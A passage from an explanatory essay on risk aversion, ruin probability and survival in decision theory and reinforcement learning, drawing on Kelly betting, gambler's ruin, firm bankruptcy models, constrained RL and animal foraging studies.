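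Doctor and colleagues point out that a rarer and worse disaster gives the same result for any finite number of rounds, which addresses Peters's possible objection that three rounds aren't a long run. The example counts equally against anyone who insists on logarithmic utility. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a strict Kelly bettor would reject any chance of losing everything, however large the reward. This matters for the argument for caution because real robots and banks can't reduce that chance to zero.

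### Samuelson's objection to compulsory log utility

Samuelson made a related objection decades before Peters's article. In *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971), he accepted that the Kelly bettor is "virtually certain" to end up richer than someone following a different rule if the series is long enough, but denied that this makes the Kelly rule best for everyone.

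The coin that pays 2 to 1 shows why. A person with square-root utility maximises

½√(1 + 2f) + ½√(1 − f),

which peaks at f = 0.5. Over a series of tosses, expected utility is this quantity multiplied by itself once per toss, so staking half is the best fixed fraction for one toss or a million. After 100 tosses, a Kelly bettor has about a 96% chance of being richer than this person, whose median wealth hasn't grown at all. But the expected square root of wealth is more than four times as high for the person who stakes half, because the rare large wins are so valuable to them. By contrast, someone with a utility of −1/wealth stakes about 12%, or roughly half the Kelly amount.

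Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (2026), in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, explain why a longer series doesn't make these people choose alike. (Their Samuelson is the economist Larry Samuelson.) For each utility function in this family, sequences with one particular mix of good and bad results account for most of the expected utility in the long run. That mix is the typical one only for the logarithm. The square-root bettor stakes as much as a Kelly bettor who thinks heads has a probability of two thirds, and the −1/wealth bettor stakes as much as one who puts it at 41%. Both judge the coin correctly, but they choose these stakes because sequences that almost never happen account for most of the utility or most of the harm.

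Eden and colleagues take no position on whether people should let such unlikely sequences guide them. Someone who finds that absurd has a reason to prefer the Kelly rule, but that reason is a view about which outcomes should count and doesn't follow from the law of large numbers. The rule's long-run advantage may also take too long to matter. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* finds that the Kelly strategy can need a very large number of bets to come out ahead when each one is risky.

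### Time averages in reinforcement learning

The dispute matters in practice in reinforcement learning, where designers must choose what a program maximises. In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023), Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, including Peters, used his coin toss to test *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm. The program started with 100 units of wealth and chose what share to stake on each toss. After 100,000 training episodes, the researchers ran the learned policy 100 times, for 1,000 tosses each.

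The researchers trained three versions of PPO. The first received its actual gains and losses as rewards, the second received the changes in the logarithm of wealth, and the third had to learn a suitable transformation of wealth from data. To find this transformation, the researchers recorded one run with everything staked, measured how the size of the swings depended on current wealth, and rescaled wealth so that the swings were about equally large at every level. When swings are proportional to wealth, this rescaling produces a logarithm.

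| What PPO received as reward | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Gains and losses | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Changes in log wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 |
| Changes on the learned scale | 17,517 | 956,884 |

The Kelly rule, a constant stake of 25%, would give a median of about 49,800, which is higher than even the best of these policies achieved. The researchers also tried exponential utility. The risk-averse version consistently learned to stake nothing, which protects the original 100 units but allows no growth.

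PPO didn't come close to maximising expected wealth, so its poor result in the first row isn't clear evidence against that objective. Staking everything on every toss has an expected final wealth of about 10^23, but when Baumann and colleagues ran the first policy a million times, the mean was only about 48,000. The fortunes that make up most of the expected value are so rare that a program learning from samples will almost never see them. This is a practical reason to reward log wealth, and it doesn't depend on the philosophical argument for doing so.

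The researchers also applied a learned transformation to two standard simulated tasks, changing the equipment between training and testing. In the first task, balancing a pole on a cart, the transformation helped slightly when the pole was twice as long. In the second, reaching a target with a jointed arm, the program with the transformation still coped when one section of the arm was longer, while the ordinary program got close to the minimum reward. Each comparison used only five training runs. The arm task also doesn't involve compounding wealth, so its result is more informative about coping with changed conditions than about growth.

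*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) reviews this method and two newer ones. One of the newer methods, from 2025, maximises a weighted mix of expected return and long-run growth. It estimates growth from the geometric mean over a sliding window of recent steps. The method learned a winning strategy for the coin and beat a standard algorithm on simulated tasks, including landing a spacecraft.

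The other method makes the program face the same choice many times within each training episode, with every result multiplying the last. Suppose the program can either take Peters's gamble or keep its wealth, and the chance of tails can vary. To maximise expected wealth, it should refuse the gamble when the chance of tails is above 56%. To maximise growth, it should refuse above 44%. Programs trained on single choices began refusing at 56%, and those trained on repeated choices began refusing near 44%. Researchers have tried all three methods only in fairly simple environments, and nobody yet has a good measure of how far a task departs from ergodicity.

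The review extends the idea from compounding to destruction with the example of a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery, minus one for each time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but carries a 1% chance per trip that someone in a crowd destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points a trip and the safe route 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route will eventually be destroyed.

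As with the robot that crosses loose sand, the designer only needs to compare expected return over the whole series of trips rather than for a single trip. The safe route has the higher expected return once the robot has at least 23 trips to make.

When some risk of destruction is unavoidable, averaging reward over unlimited time fails to distinguish large risks from small ones. A robot with a 1% chance of destruction per trip and one with a 0.001% chance will both be destroyed eventually, so both have a long-run average reward of zero, even though the first would last 100 trips on average and the second 100,000.

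## Whether a risk-neutral agent already counts the lost future

The strongest objection to premise 4, the claim that decision-makers who face ruin should trade some expected return for steadiness, is that adding risk aversion would count the same loss twice. Ruin ends all further reward, so expected total return already falls by everything the run would have earned afterwards. Expected total return therefore favours a robot that lasts longer, whereas average reward over unlimited time does not.

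### How expected return prices ruin

Suppose a machine earns a reward g at each step and then fails permanently with probability p. Let V be its expected return while it still works. It earns g now, and with probability 1 − p it reaches the next step with the same prospects as before, which the discount factor γ reduces. So

V = g + γ(1 − p)V, which gives V = g / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

Failure loses the continuation value γV, so the risk at each step reduces the expected return by pγV. Without discounting, V is g/p, the reward per step multiplied by the machine's average life.

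Suppose the machine has two modes. The careful mode earns 1 per step with a failure chance of 0.001, and the fast mode earns 1.5 with a failure chance of 0.002. Without discounting, the expected total is 1,000 for the careful mode and 750 for the fast mode. A risk-neutral owner therefore chooses the careful mode, even though the fast one earns more per step.

Using the fast mode for one step gains 0.5 and adds 0.001 to the chance of losing the continuation value. The trade is worthwhile only if the continuation value is below 500, and here it is nearly 1,000.

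Risk aversion wouldn't change this choice, because the careful mode has the better chance of reaching any total above 1.5. Its chance of reaching 500, for example, is 61%, against 51% for the fast mode. So almost anyone who prefers more to less should choose the careful mode, whatever their attitude to risk.

### Why discounting reverses the choice

With a discount factor of 0.99, the same calculation favours the fast mode.

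| Discount factor | Value of careful mode | Value of fast mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 750 |
| 0.9999 | 909 | 714 |
| 0.999 | 500 | 500 |
| 0.99 | 91 | 125 |
| 0.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |

The machine still lasts only 500 steps on average in fast mode, but a reward 500 steps away now has less than 1% of its full weight. The continuation value is about 124, so the extra risk lowers the expected return by about 0.12 per step, which is less than the gain of 0.5.

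*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) treats the discount factor as the probability that the run continues to the next step. Under this interpretation, a factor of 0.99 represents a 1% chance per step that something else ends the run, ten times the careful mode's own failure chance. If that danger is real, perhaps because a sponsor may withdraw funding at any time, the fast mode is the right choice. A machine in careful mode would probably not run long enough to benefit from it. But if the designer chose 0.99 only for convenience, the preference for the fast mode is a mistake, and the simplest correction is a discount factor above 0.999.

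Expected return counts the lost future, but only at the weight set by the discount factor. A fixed end date has a similar effect. Over a mission of 365 steps without discounting, the fast mode earns 389 on average and the careful mode 306. In a longer mission, an owner who can switch modes should use the careful one until about 550 steps remain, then the fast one, because the continuation value is below 500 from that point on.

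Ruin also has to be worse than carrying on. If the machine's only reward is −1 for each unit of energy it uses, its best policy is to fail as soon as possible. Adding a constant to every reward does not change which policy is best in problems that never end early, but when a run can end early, a positive constant makes survival more valuable.

Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) make this connection exact in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They study a program that must maximise reward while keeping its probability of surviving to a random stopping time above a set level. A standard way to handle such a limit is to add survival to the objective with a weight η. They prove that, for a fixed η, this is equivalent to adding η to the reward at every step. In the two-mode example with a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 4.6 per step is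 enough to make the careful mode better.

They also trained a simulated human body with 90 muscles to walk. The program treated breaches of limits on speed, joint torque and similar quantities as a chance that the run would end. Its reward was 1 minus a measure of effort, and the constant 1 already encouraged survival, so they didn't need to tune a separate penalty. A designer can therefore make a risk-neutral program avoid ending the run more strongly without penalising variance.

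### The firm that maximises value and goes bankrupt

Economists have asked a related question about companies. A traditional defence of the assumption that firms maximise profit, which Milton Friedman made famous, is that competition eliminates those that don't. In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, Dutta and Radner (1999) examined this defence with a model in which firms can go bankrupt.

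In the simplest version, a firm starts with some cash. Its earnings over any period follow a bell curve, with mean m and variance s per year, and don't depend on earlier earnings. The owner can pay cash out to investors but can't add more, and the firm fails when its cash reaches zero. The investors are risk-neutral and value the firm at its expected total payouts before failure, discounted at interest rate r.

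Dutta and Radner have good reason to count payouts instead of earnings. An owner who maximised discounted earnings would never pay investors anything, since every payout brings bankruptcy closer without adding to earnings.

The best policy is to pay out nothing while cash is below a critical level, b*, and to pay out any excess above b* immediately. A dollar paid out is worth a dollar to investors, and a dollar kept is worth however much it raises the value of the firm. When cash is low, keeping a dollar is worth more than a dollar because it makes bankruptcy less likely. The value of keeping a dollar falls as cash builds up, and at b* it is exactly a dollar.

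The firm's value is therefore a concave function of its cash, like the utility function of a risk-averse person. Dutta and Radner point out that bankruptcy alone produces this concavity. The effect on behaviour is clearest in a second version of the model, where the owner also chooses among activities with different means and variances. A firm that has almost run out of cash picks the activity with the highest ratio of mean to variance, just as it would if it cared only about survival. At b*, it picks the highest mean regardless of variance. Under some further assumptions, it accepts steadily more variance as its cash grows.

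A risk-neutral owner therefore behaves cautiously near bankruptcy and boldly further away. Yet Dutta and Radner prove that a firm run this way fails with probability 1, and that its expected time to failure is finite. Its cash never rises above b*. Each time the cash reaches that level, there is some chance that losses will exhaust it before it returns, so over enough cycles the firm fails.

"Eventually" can mean very different lengths of time. Suppose a firm earns $1 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $2 million. The formulas in Dutta and Radner's proofs give these results:

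| Interest rate | Cash level above which the firm pays out | Average life from that level |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $12.2 million | about 890 years |
| 5% | $8.4 million | about 120 years |
| 10% | $5.7 million | about 28 years |

A higher interest rate has the same effect as a lower discount factor in the two-mode example. It reduces the value of the distant future, so the owner spends less on protecting it.

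Maximising value and surviving are different aims. At an interest rate of 5%, the firm with $8.4 million in cash is worth $20 million to its investors if it follows the policy that maximises value. If it instead paid out a steady $0.5 million a year, its cash would tend to build up and it would have an 88% chance of never failing, but the payouts would be worth only about $9.4 million. If it never paid anything out, it would have a 98.5% chance of never failing and be worth nothing to its investors. An owner who follows the value-maximising policy has taken bankruptcy into account, and accepts the risk because the cash that would prevent it is worth more outside the firm.

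Dutta and Radner acknowledge that the payout rule produces their result. A rover doesn't become more fragile by sending its data home, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The model also assumes that the firm can't raise new money, which is why cash is so valuable when it runs low. *Precautionary Saving in a Financially-Constrained Firm* (Abel and Panageas, 2020) similarly treats such a firm's cash as precautionary saving. Dutta and Radner argue that allowing refinancing would make little difference if it became more expensive each time, because the owners would eventually prefer to scrap the firm. Limited liability can weaken the incentive for caution near bankruptcy because it lets owners escape part of the cost of failure.

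Their conclusion about competition is the reverse of Friedman's. If firms differ enough in how productive they could be, investors will fund some that don't maximise profit but still offer a competitive return. Some of these firms can survive forever, so after a long time almost all surviving firms will be ones that don't maximise profit. A survey of very old companies might therefore find that most are cautious, even if their caution cost their investors money.

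### People who protect survival at the expense of earnings

In *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment*, Oprea (2014) had people play a version of this problem for real money. Each participant managed a cash balance that rose and fell at random, rising slightly more often than it fell. They set a threshold, and the computer paid them any cash above it. If the balance reached zero, they were bankrupt for the rest of the round. Each round ended at a random time and any remaining cash disappeared, but participants kept what they had already been paid.

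Participants moved towards the most profitable threshold when it also gave a good chance of survival, but persistently kept too much cash in the account when it gave a poor chance. Changes to the feedback, the parameters and the way Oprea described the task didn't eliminate this behaviour.

Risk aversion would have had the opposite effect, even though this behavior resembles it. In the online *Supplement* to the article (2014), Oprea calculated the best threshold for people with exponential utility. Where profit and survival conflicted, a nearly risk-neutral person should have chosen a threshold of 7. More risk-averse people should have chosen 6, 4 or 2, and an extremely risk-averse person should have chosen 0. With a threshold of 0, the person withdraws all the cash immediately, which bankrupts the account but makes the payment certain.

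Cash left in the account was always at risk, so participants could make their earnings steadier by withdrawing it sooner. The typical participant hoarded cash instead, which made earnings both lower on average and more variable. Oprea attributes the hoarding to a widespread bias towards survival.

This is a serious problem for premise 4, which treats steadier returns as a way to prevent ruin. In Oprea's experiment, someone who cared enough about steady returns would have chosen certain ruin. Anyone who wants a system to survive should therefore check that its risk-averse objective rewards survival.

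### Whether reward can express risk aversion

If expected return leaves out something that matters, another option is to change the reward. Bisi (2022), in *Algorithms for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, reports a common slogan for this view, "reward is not money". A trading program's reward doesn't have to be its profit, and the designer can choose any numbers that lead to the desired behaviour when the program maximises their expected total. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that every goal can be expressed this way.

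Bisi replies that even if a suitable reward exists, finding it may be difficult, and may even require solving the risk-averse problem first.

In one sense, the slogan is correct. Suppose the rock-collecting robot's owners again value a total of x samples at √x. The designer can set each day's reward to the increase in that value. Seven samples are then worth √7, or about 2.65, to a robot that has none, but only √16 − √9 = 1 to one that already has nine. Maximising the expected total of these rewards is the same as maximising the owners' expected utility. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) shows that a reward of this kind exists for any preferences that satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, if the reward can depend on everything that has happened so far.

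Standard algorithms use a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the latest step. Bowling and colleagues prove that this requires a fifth axiom. Roughly, adding the same step before two possible futures must multiply the difference in their values by the same factor for any two futures. The robot's owners violate this axiom. Already having nine samples reduces the value of seven more from 2.65 to 1, a factor of 0.38, but reduces the value of sixteen more from 4 to 2, a factor of 0.5.

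In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, if two Markov rewards rank every conceivable run in the same order, the return from one must be a straight-line function of the return from the other. So no Markov reward can have a return equal to the logarithm of another's return, or to any other standard risk-averse function of it. Their earlier workshop paper, *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, uses risk aversion as one of its three counterexamples.

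That title seems too strong, because adding the running total to the state often solves the problem. Bowling and colleagues give an example in which chance first awards 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent then adds 0 or 1. Suppose the agent's score is the average total minus three times its variance. Always choosing 1 scores 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first award guarantees a total of 1, so it scores 1. Whatever its reward, an agent can follow this policy only if it remembers the first award.

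Even a perfect memory isn't always enough, because no reward design can reproduce an objective that isn't an expected utility, as *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) explains. The variance penalty is one such objective. Under it, a coin toss between totals of 0 and 2 has a mean of 1 and a penalty of 3, so it scores −2, which is worse than a certain 0. But any reward that makes 2 better than 0 must also make the toss better than a certain 0.

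In a weaker sense, reward can express almost anything. Skalse and Abate note that any policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal under some Markov reward, because the designer can reward the agent for following it. But the designer must then know the right policy in advance, as Bisi points out. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) provides efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward or establish that none exists, but someone must first specify the task, for example by listing the acceptable policies.

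Some of this dispute comes from using "reward" in two ways. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, argue that a reward of 7 gets its meaning only from the preferences it represents. On that reading, rewards already include any caution, so premise 4 makes a substantial claim only if reward measures something like money or rock samples.

### What is left for explicit risk aversion

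Maximizing expected return can still lead to too little caution if the model omits costs, uses a short horizon or relies on bad estimates. An owner who notices these errors can correct them without becoming risk-averse. A risk-averse objective corrects them less precisely, and Oprea's results show that it can make things worse.

A failure often does harm beyond the loss of the machine's own future earnings. It may injure bystanders, and a driverless-car crash may stop a whole fleet. In the two-mode example with a discount factor of 0.99, an additional penalty of a little over 450 per failure makes the careful mode better. If the designer can estimate the additional harm, it belongs in the reward.

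The horizon may also be shorter than the period the owner cares about. Over 365 steps the fast mode earns more, but the machine survives in 48% of runs, compared with 69% in careful mode. If a machine still working at the end is worth more than about 390 to the owner, the careful mode is better overall.

Failure chances are harder to correct because rare failures provide little data. A 1,000-step test would finish without a failure 37% of the time in careful mode and 14% in fast mode, so a clean record is weak evidence of which mode is safer. Uncertainty can also make a dangerous option look better. Suppose the fast mode's failure chance is equally likely to be 0.0005 or 0.0035. The average is still 0.002, but the undiscounted value is either 3,000 or 429, an average of about 1,714. A risk-neutral owner would switch from the careful mode, worth 1,000, to the fast one.

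This happens because average life is 1/p, so even a possibility that the failure chance is very low raises the average value a great deal. The same effect appears in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022), which derives the chance of survival when the failure rate is unknown. With a known rate of 1% per step, the chance of lasting 500 steps is about 0.7%. If the rate is uncertain but averages 1%, the chance can be as high as 17% under one common model of the uncertainty. Switching to the fast mode is correct if the owner's probabilities are sound, but if the lower figure is only a hopeful guess, it is safer to plan with a higher failure chance.

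A real preference for steadiness, by contrast, can remain when the model is accurate. Suppose a team has one machine and 365 steps, and the project succeeds only if it collects at least 300 samples. The careful mode reaches that target in 74% of runs and the fast mode in 67%. The team should therefore choose the careful mode, even though it collects fewer samples on average.

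## Whether more variability means more ruin

Premise 3 of the argument for caution is that a policy with more variable results leads to ruin more often. The premise is easiest to test for a decision-maker with a *reserve*, an amount that rises and falls at random, where the run ends if it reaches zero. A firm's cash and a robot's battery charge are both reserves.

### Gambler's ruin and the drift formula

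Blaise Pascal posed an early version of the problem to Pierre de Fermat in 1656, and mathematicians now call it *gambler's ruin*. Suppose a gambler with $10 bets $1 at a time for as long as the money lasts, winning each bet with probability p and losing with probability q = 1 − p. Let r be the chance of ever being $1 down. The first bet achieves this with probability q. With probability p the gambler instead goes $1 up and must then fall by $1 twice, which has a chance of r². So

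r = q + pr²,

which has the solutions r = 1 and r = q/p. If p is greater than q, the second is the right one. To lose all $10, the gambler must fall by $1 ten times, so the ruin probability is (q/p)^10. With a 55% chance of winning each bet, that is about 13%. If the odds are even or worse, ruin is certain.

Most reserves move by small amounts all the time. Suppose a reserve of x gains m a day on average, with a variance of s a day. Very frequent small bets can imitate it. In each short interval of h days, let the reserve move up or down by √(sh), and let it move up with probability ½(1 + m√(h/s)). Its average gain per interval is then mh and its variance is about sh. The reserve must fall by one step x/√(sh) times to reach zero, and q/p is about 1 − 2m√(h/s). Raising that ratio to the power x/√(sh) and letting h shrink gives

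ruin probability = exp(−2mx/s),

where exp(y) means e^y.

With a reserve of 10 and an average gain of 1 a day, the ruin probability is about 0.7% if the variance is 4 and about 29% if it is 16. Premise 3 holds here, since the two policies differ only in variance. At the higher variance, the reserve would have to start at 40 to bring the ruin probability back to 0.7%. *A Note on the Ruin Problem with Risky Investments* describes the formula as a well-known "back of the envelope" calculation for insurers.

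The formula depends on m and s only through the ratio m/s. Bäuerle and Bayraktar (2012) prove in *A Note on Applications of Stochastic Ordering to Control Problems in Insurance* that choosing the highest available ratio at every moment minimises the probability of ruin. Ruin depends on the path a reserve takes, not on how quickly it moves along it, so they can give each policy its own clock. The clock runs faster when variance is high, so that every policy has a variance of 1 per tick and an average gain of m/s per tick. If two policies receive identical shocks on these clocks, the reserve under the policy with the higher ratio never falls below the other.

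One application is an insurer that can pass a share of its risk to another company. Suppose the insurer earns 0.3 a year on average with a variance of 1, and passing on all its risk would cost 0.4 a year. If it keeps a share u of the risk, its average income is 0.4u − 0.1 and its variance is u².

| Share of risk kept | Average income | Variance | Ruin probability with a reserve of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
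| 100% | 0.30 | 1 | 5.0% |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1.8% |
| 30% | 0.02 | 0.09 | 11% |

The insurer is least likely to be ruined if it keeps half the risk. It gives up two thirds of its average income for a lower chance of ruin, which is the kind of trade that premise 4 supports. Passing on more risk than that lowers the variance further but makes ruin more likely, because the insurer then earns too little to recover from losses.

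### Policies that fail steadily

A policy can also have a low variance because it nearly always fails. Suppose a run earns 1 if it reaches its goal and 0 if it ends in ruin. If the ruin probability is ρ, the return variance is ρ(1 − ρ). The variance is 0.09 whether the ruin probability is 10% or 90%, and it is 0 when ruin is certain.

Penalising variance can favour ruin. If the penalty is three times the variance, as in Bowling and colleagues' example, certain ruin scores higher than an even chance of success.

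Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, found the same problem in a simulated six-by-six grid. Eleven squares along two edges were *error states*, which ended the run without a reward. Two other squares were goals that gave a reward of 1, one close to the error states and one in the far corner. Each move had a 21% chance of going in a wrong direction, and a discount factor of 0.9 favoured short routes. Heading as fast as possible for the error states produced no more variance than doing the same for the goals. Judging policies by their worst outcome didn't help either, because bad luck could leave any policy with no reward.

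Their alternative is to maximise expected return while keeping the probability of entering an error state below a set limit, an approach that planners of space missions also use. The program learns two numbers for each action in each state: the expected return and the chance of ending in an error state. It can learn both in the same way, because that chance equals the expected total of a cost that is 1 on entering an error state and 0 otherwise. It then ranks actions by

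ξ × expected return − chance of an error state.

The program starts with ξ = 0, which gives the least risky policy, and raises ξ until the risk in some state exceeds the limit.

On the grid, the least risky policy had an average value of 0.442 across the starting squares. The policy that ignored risk had a value of 0.46, but it exceeded the 13% limit from two squares. The method found a policy between these extremes that stayed within the limit from every square, so meeting the limit reduced the value by at most about 4%.

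Geibel and Wysotzki also show that, if return and risk have the same discount factor, ranking actions with a fixed ξ is equivalent to adding a penalty of 1/ξ for entering an error state. A risk-neutral program with that penalty would therefore behave the same way. The advantage of their method is that the designer can choose an acceptable probability of entering an error state and let the program find the penalty.

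Their second experiment involved a tank that feeds a distillation column, which separates liquids in a chemical plant. The column works best when the tank releases 0.8 units of liquid per step, so the reward was minus the squared difference between the outflow and 0.8. The tank's level started at 0.4 and had to stay between 0.25 and 0.75 for 16 steps, while the inflow varied at random.

Always releasing 0.8 gives a perfect return of 0 in every run, so the return has no variance. But with the inflows in the experiment, it would push the tank's level outside the limits in more than 40% of runs. Geibel and Wysotzki tested an existing algorithm with a setting that ranges from seeking variation in returns to avoiding it. Changing the setting made no real difference to what the algorithm learned. The return did not include the tank's level, so no choice of setting could have protected the tank.

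With a 10% limit on failures, their method kept the total squared difference to 0.02, compared with 0.048 for an earlier method. The comparison favors their method because their controller could react to the tank's level, while the earlier one fixed every flow in advance. When they also fixed the flows in advance, their total was 0.062.

### Variability that does no harm

A reserve can have a high variance without being in danger of ruin, as with the robot that occasionally finds fifty samples at once. The next table compares three reserves that each start at 10 and have an average daily gain of 1 and a daily variance of 9.

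| Daily change | Chance of ever running out |
|---|---|
| +10 with probability 10%, otherwise 0 | 0% |
| +4 or −2 with equal probability | 9% |
| −8 with probability 10%, otherwise +2 | 15% |

The drift formula gives an 11% chance of ruin for all three reserves. This is close for the second, whose shocks are symmetric around the average, but wrong for the first, which never falls. The third is the most dangerous, yet it may look the steadiest. It has a 48% chance of gaining exactly 2 every day for a week, and someone who judged it by that week would estimate its variance as zero.

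The formula gives the same answer for these reserves because it replaces the real process with one that matches only its mean and variance, as *On approximations for the distribution of the time of first level crossing* (2018) explains. If rare losses are so large that the variance is infinite, the formula can't give a useful answer, and researchers have proposed other random processes for that case.

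Investors have long used measures of *downside risk*, which count only results below the average or a target, and so don't penalise windfalls. These measures wouldn't have helped with the distillation tank, because the policy that endangered it never had a bad return.

### When the steady choice leads to ruin

Sometimes a decision-maker will fail unless something unusual happens. Suppose a gambler has $2, needs $6 within four plays, and has a 40% chance of winning each one. A win pays as much as the stake. *How to Gamble If You're In a Hurry* (Ekhad and Zeilberger, 2011) describes a similar case, in which a debtor must repay a loan shark by a deadline or die.

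The best plan comes from working backwards. For each amount of money and number of plays left, the gambler picks the stake that maximises

0.4 × (chance of success after a win) + 0.6 × (chance of success after a loss).

With one play left, a gambler with $3, $4 or $5 can stake enough to have a 40% chance of reaching $6, while a gambler with $2 or less has no chance. With two plays left, a gambler with $2 needs two wins in a row, which has a 16% chance. With three plays left, a gambler with $4 should stake $2. A win reaches $6, and a loss leaves $2 with two plays to go, so the chance of success is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 49.6%. Staking the whole $2 at the start gives a 40% chance of reaching that position, so the overall chance of success is 19.8%.

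Staking $1 first and then choosing the best stakes works equally well. But a gambler who always stakes $1 must win all four plays, and the chance of that is only 2.6%. Keeping the $2 eliminates variance but cannot succeed. Each dollar staked loses 20 cents on average, so the plan most likely to save the gambler has a lower average result and a higher variance than doing nothing.

*Bold play* means staking everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved that when the odds are unfavourable and there is no deadline, bold play gives the best chance of reaching the target. Schweinsberg (2018) describes this result and its exceptions in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*.

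The reason is clearest for a gambler who has $10, wants $20 and again wins 40% of plays. The gambler finishes with either $20 or nothing, so the chance of success is the average final amount divided by $20. That average is $10 minus 20 cents for every dollar staked, so the gambler should stake as little in total as possible. With bold play, the gambler stakes $10 once and succeeds 40% of the time. Betting $1 at a time prolongs play, so the gambler stakes about $48 on average and succeeds only 1.7% of the time.

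A limit on stakes can make a slightly smaller bet better. Suppose a gambler has $49, wants $100 and can stake at most $30 per play. If the gambler stakes $30 and loses, $19 is left, and three wins can raise that only to $98. Staking $29 leaves $20 after a loss, and three wins can raise that to $100. If the chance of winning each play is low enough, the smaller stake is better.

When the odds are favourable, small bets are safest. Ekhad and Zeilberger consider a gambler who has $100, wants $200 and wins 60% of plays. Bold play, which here means betting all $100 at once, succeeds 60% of the time and takes one round. Betting $1 at a time is almost certain to succeed but takes 500 rounds on average. Betting about a tenth of the money each time succeeds more than 99.98% of the time and takes about 45 rounds.

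The low-battery robot that Kuindersma and colleagues described is in a similar position to the gambler who needs $6. The owners of a nearly insolvent bank may also have a reason to gamble.

### The energy-budget rule

Biologists study the same choice in small birds, which can starve during a single winter night. Suppose a bird needs 100 units of energy in reserve at dusk to survive until morning, and its reserves at dusk follow a bell curve. Its chance of survival depends on both the average and the standard deviation of those reserves.

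| Average reserves at dusk | Survival if standard deviation is 10 | Survival if standard deviation is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | almost 100% | 98% |
| 110 | 84% | 69% |
| 90 | 16% | 31% |
| 60 | almost 0% | 2% |

More variability moves the chance of survival closer to 50%, whether it was higher or lower before. This leads to the *energy-budget rule*: a bird that expects to have enough energy to survive should choose steady food, and one that expects to fall short should choose variable food with the same average.

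*Irrational risk aversion in an ant* (De Agrò, Grimwade and colleagues, 2021) describes the 1980 experiment that started this research. Small birds called yellow-eyed juncos chose between a feeder with a constant number of seeds and one with a varying number but the same average. They preferred the constant feeder when they had plenty of energy and the variable one when they were short of it.

Later experiments have often failed to find this switch. Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, find support in only 10 of 35 studies that changed animals' energy budgets. They defend the rule by pointing out that variability makes little difference to survival when average reserves are far from the threshold, as the top and bottom rows of the table show. Animals would then face little evolutionary pressure to choose correctly. Negative results are also more common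 in larger species, which can usually survive a night without food. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the rule harder to test, because almost any behaviour is consistent with the rule when reserves are far from the threshold.

Recent results are still mixed. Banerjee and Thaker (2025), in *Risk-sensitive foraging in a tropical lizard*, trained 46 lizards to tell apart a dish that always held two mealworms and one that held either none or four. Lizards that could feed every day chose the constant dish 9.9 times on average and the variable one 7.3 times. Lizards that had gone 48 hours without food chose the variable dish 10 times and the constant one 7.5 times. The rule predicts this switch, but the two groups' body mass changed by similar amounts, so it isn't clear that the hungry lizards were heading for starvation.

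Mice did the opposite in *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice*. They were indifferent to risk when they had enough food and water, and became risk-averse when deprived of either. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, Garcia and Wikenheiser (2025) found that four rats avoided variable food when food was plentiful and were indifferent when it was scarcer. Their preferences shifted in the direction the rule predicts, but the rats received extra food outside the task and were never in danger of starving.

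Some animals may avoid variable food because of how they perceive amounts. When De Agrò and colleagues offered ants steady and variable sugar solutions with the same average strength, 58 of 64 ants chose the steady one. When the variable solution was 45% stronger on average, 48 of 64 still chose the steady one. They showed no clear preference when the two had the same geometric mean, as expected if ants perceive sweetness on a roughly logarithmic scale. Protecting the colony's survival is a less likely explanation, because a colony pools food from many ants, so one ant's poor foraging does it little harm.

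The table's arithmetic is correct whether or not animals follow it, but it assumes that the bird can die only at night. Lim and colleagues note that a bird may also starve during the day if its reserves fall to a lower, lethal level. A bird with dangerously low reserves in the morning may do better with steady food, even if it expects to fall short by dusk. It should gamble later in the day, when it has less time to survive before nightfall.

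### When lower variance is a sound substitute

A designer can use lower variance as a proxy for lower ruin probability if the reserve tends to grow, is expected to stay above the required level, and has roughly symmetric shocks.

When a reserve does not grow on average, less variability can make ruin more predictable. Suppose a reserve of 10 loses 1 a day on average. It will eventually run out, but its chance of lasting 20 days is about 7% if the daily variance is 4 and 12% if it is 16.

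A reserve can grow and still be too low when it matters. If the gambler with $2 had a 60% chance of winning each play instead of 40%, every bet would be favourable. Yet the best plan for reaching $6 within four plays would still be bold, with a 45% chance of success, compared with 13% for staking $1 each time.

When shocks are roughly symmetric, low variance also means small losses. A designer needs a long record to check this, because the most dangerous reserves may go for weeks without a large loss.

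Even under these conditions, variance is a fair way to compare policies only when their average gains are similar. When the averages differ, the ratio m/s is the better guide. The designer must also measure the variance of the reserve itself, such as the level in the tank, because the return may not include the reserve. If any of these conditions fails, estimating the ruin probability directly is safer, although this takes a great deal of data when ruin is rare.

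## Rules for risk-averse choice and how they behave over time

Researchers have proposed several rules for cautious choice besides penalising variance. Each reduces the distribution of possible returns to a single score, and the rules can rank the same policies very differently. Under some of them, a decision-maker who recalculates partway through a run will want to abandon the plan they chose at the start.

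### Five rules and four policies

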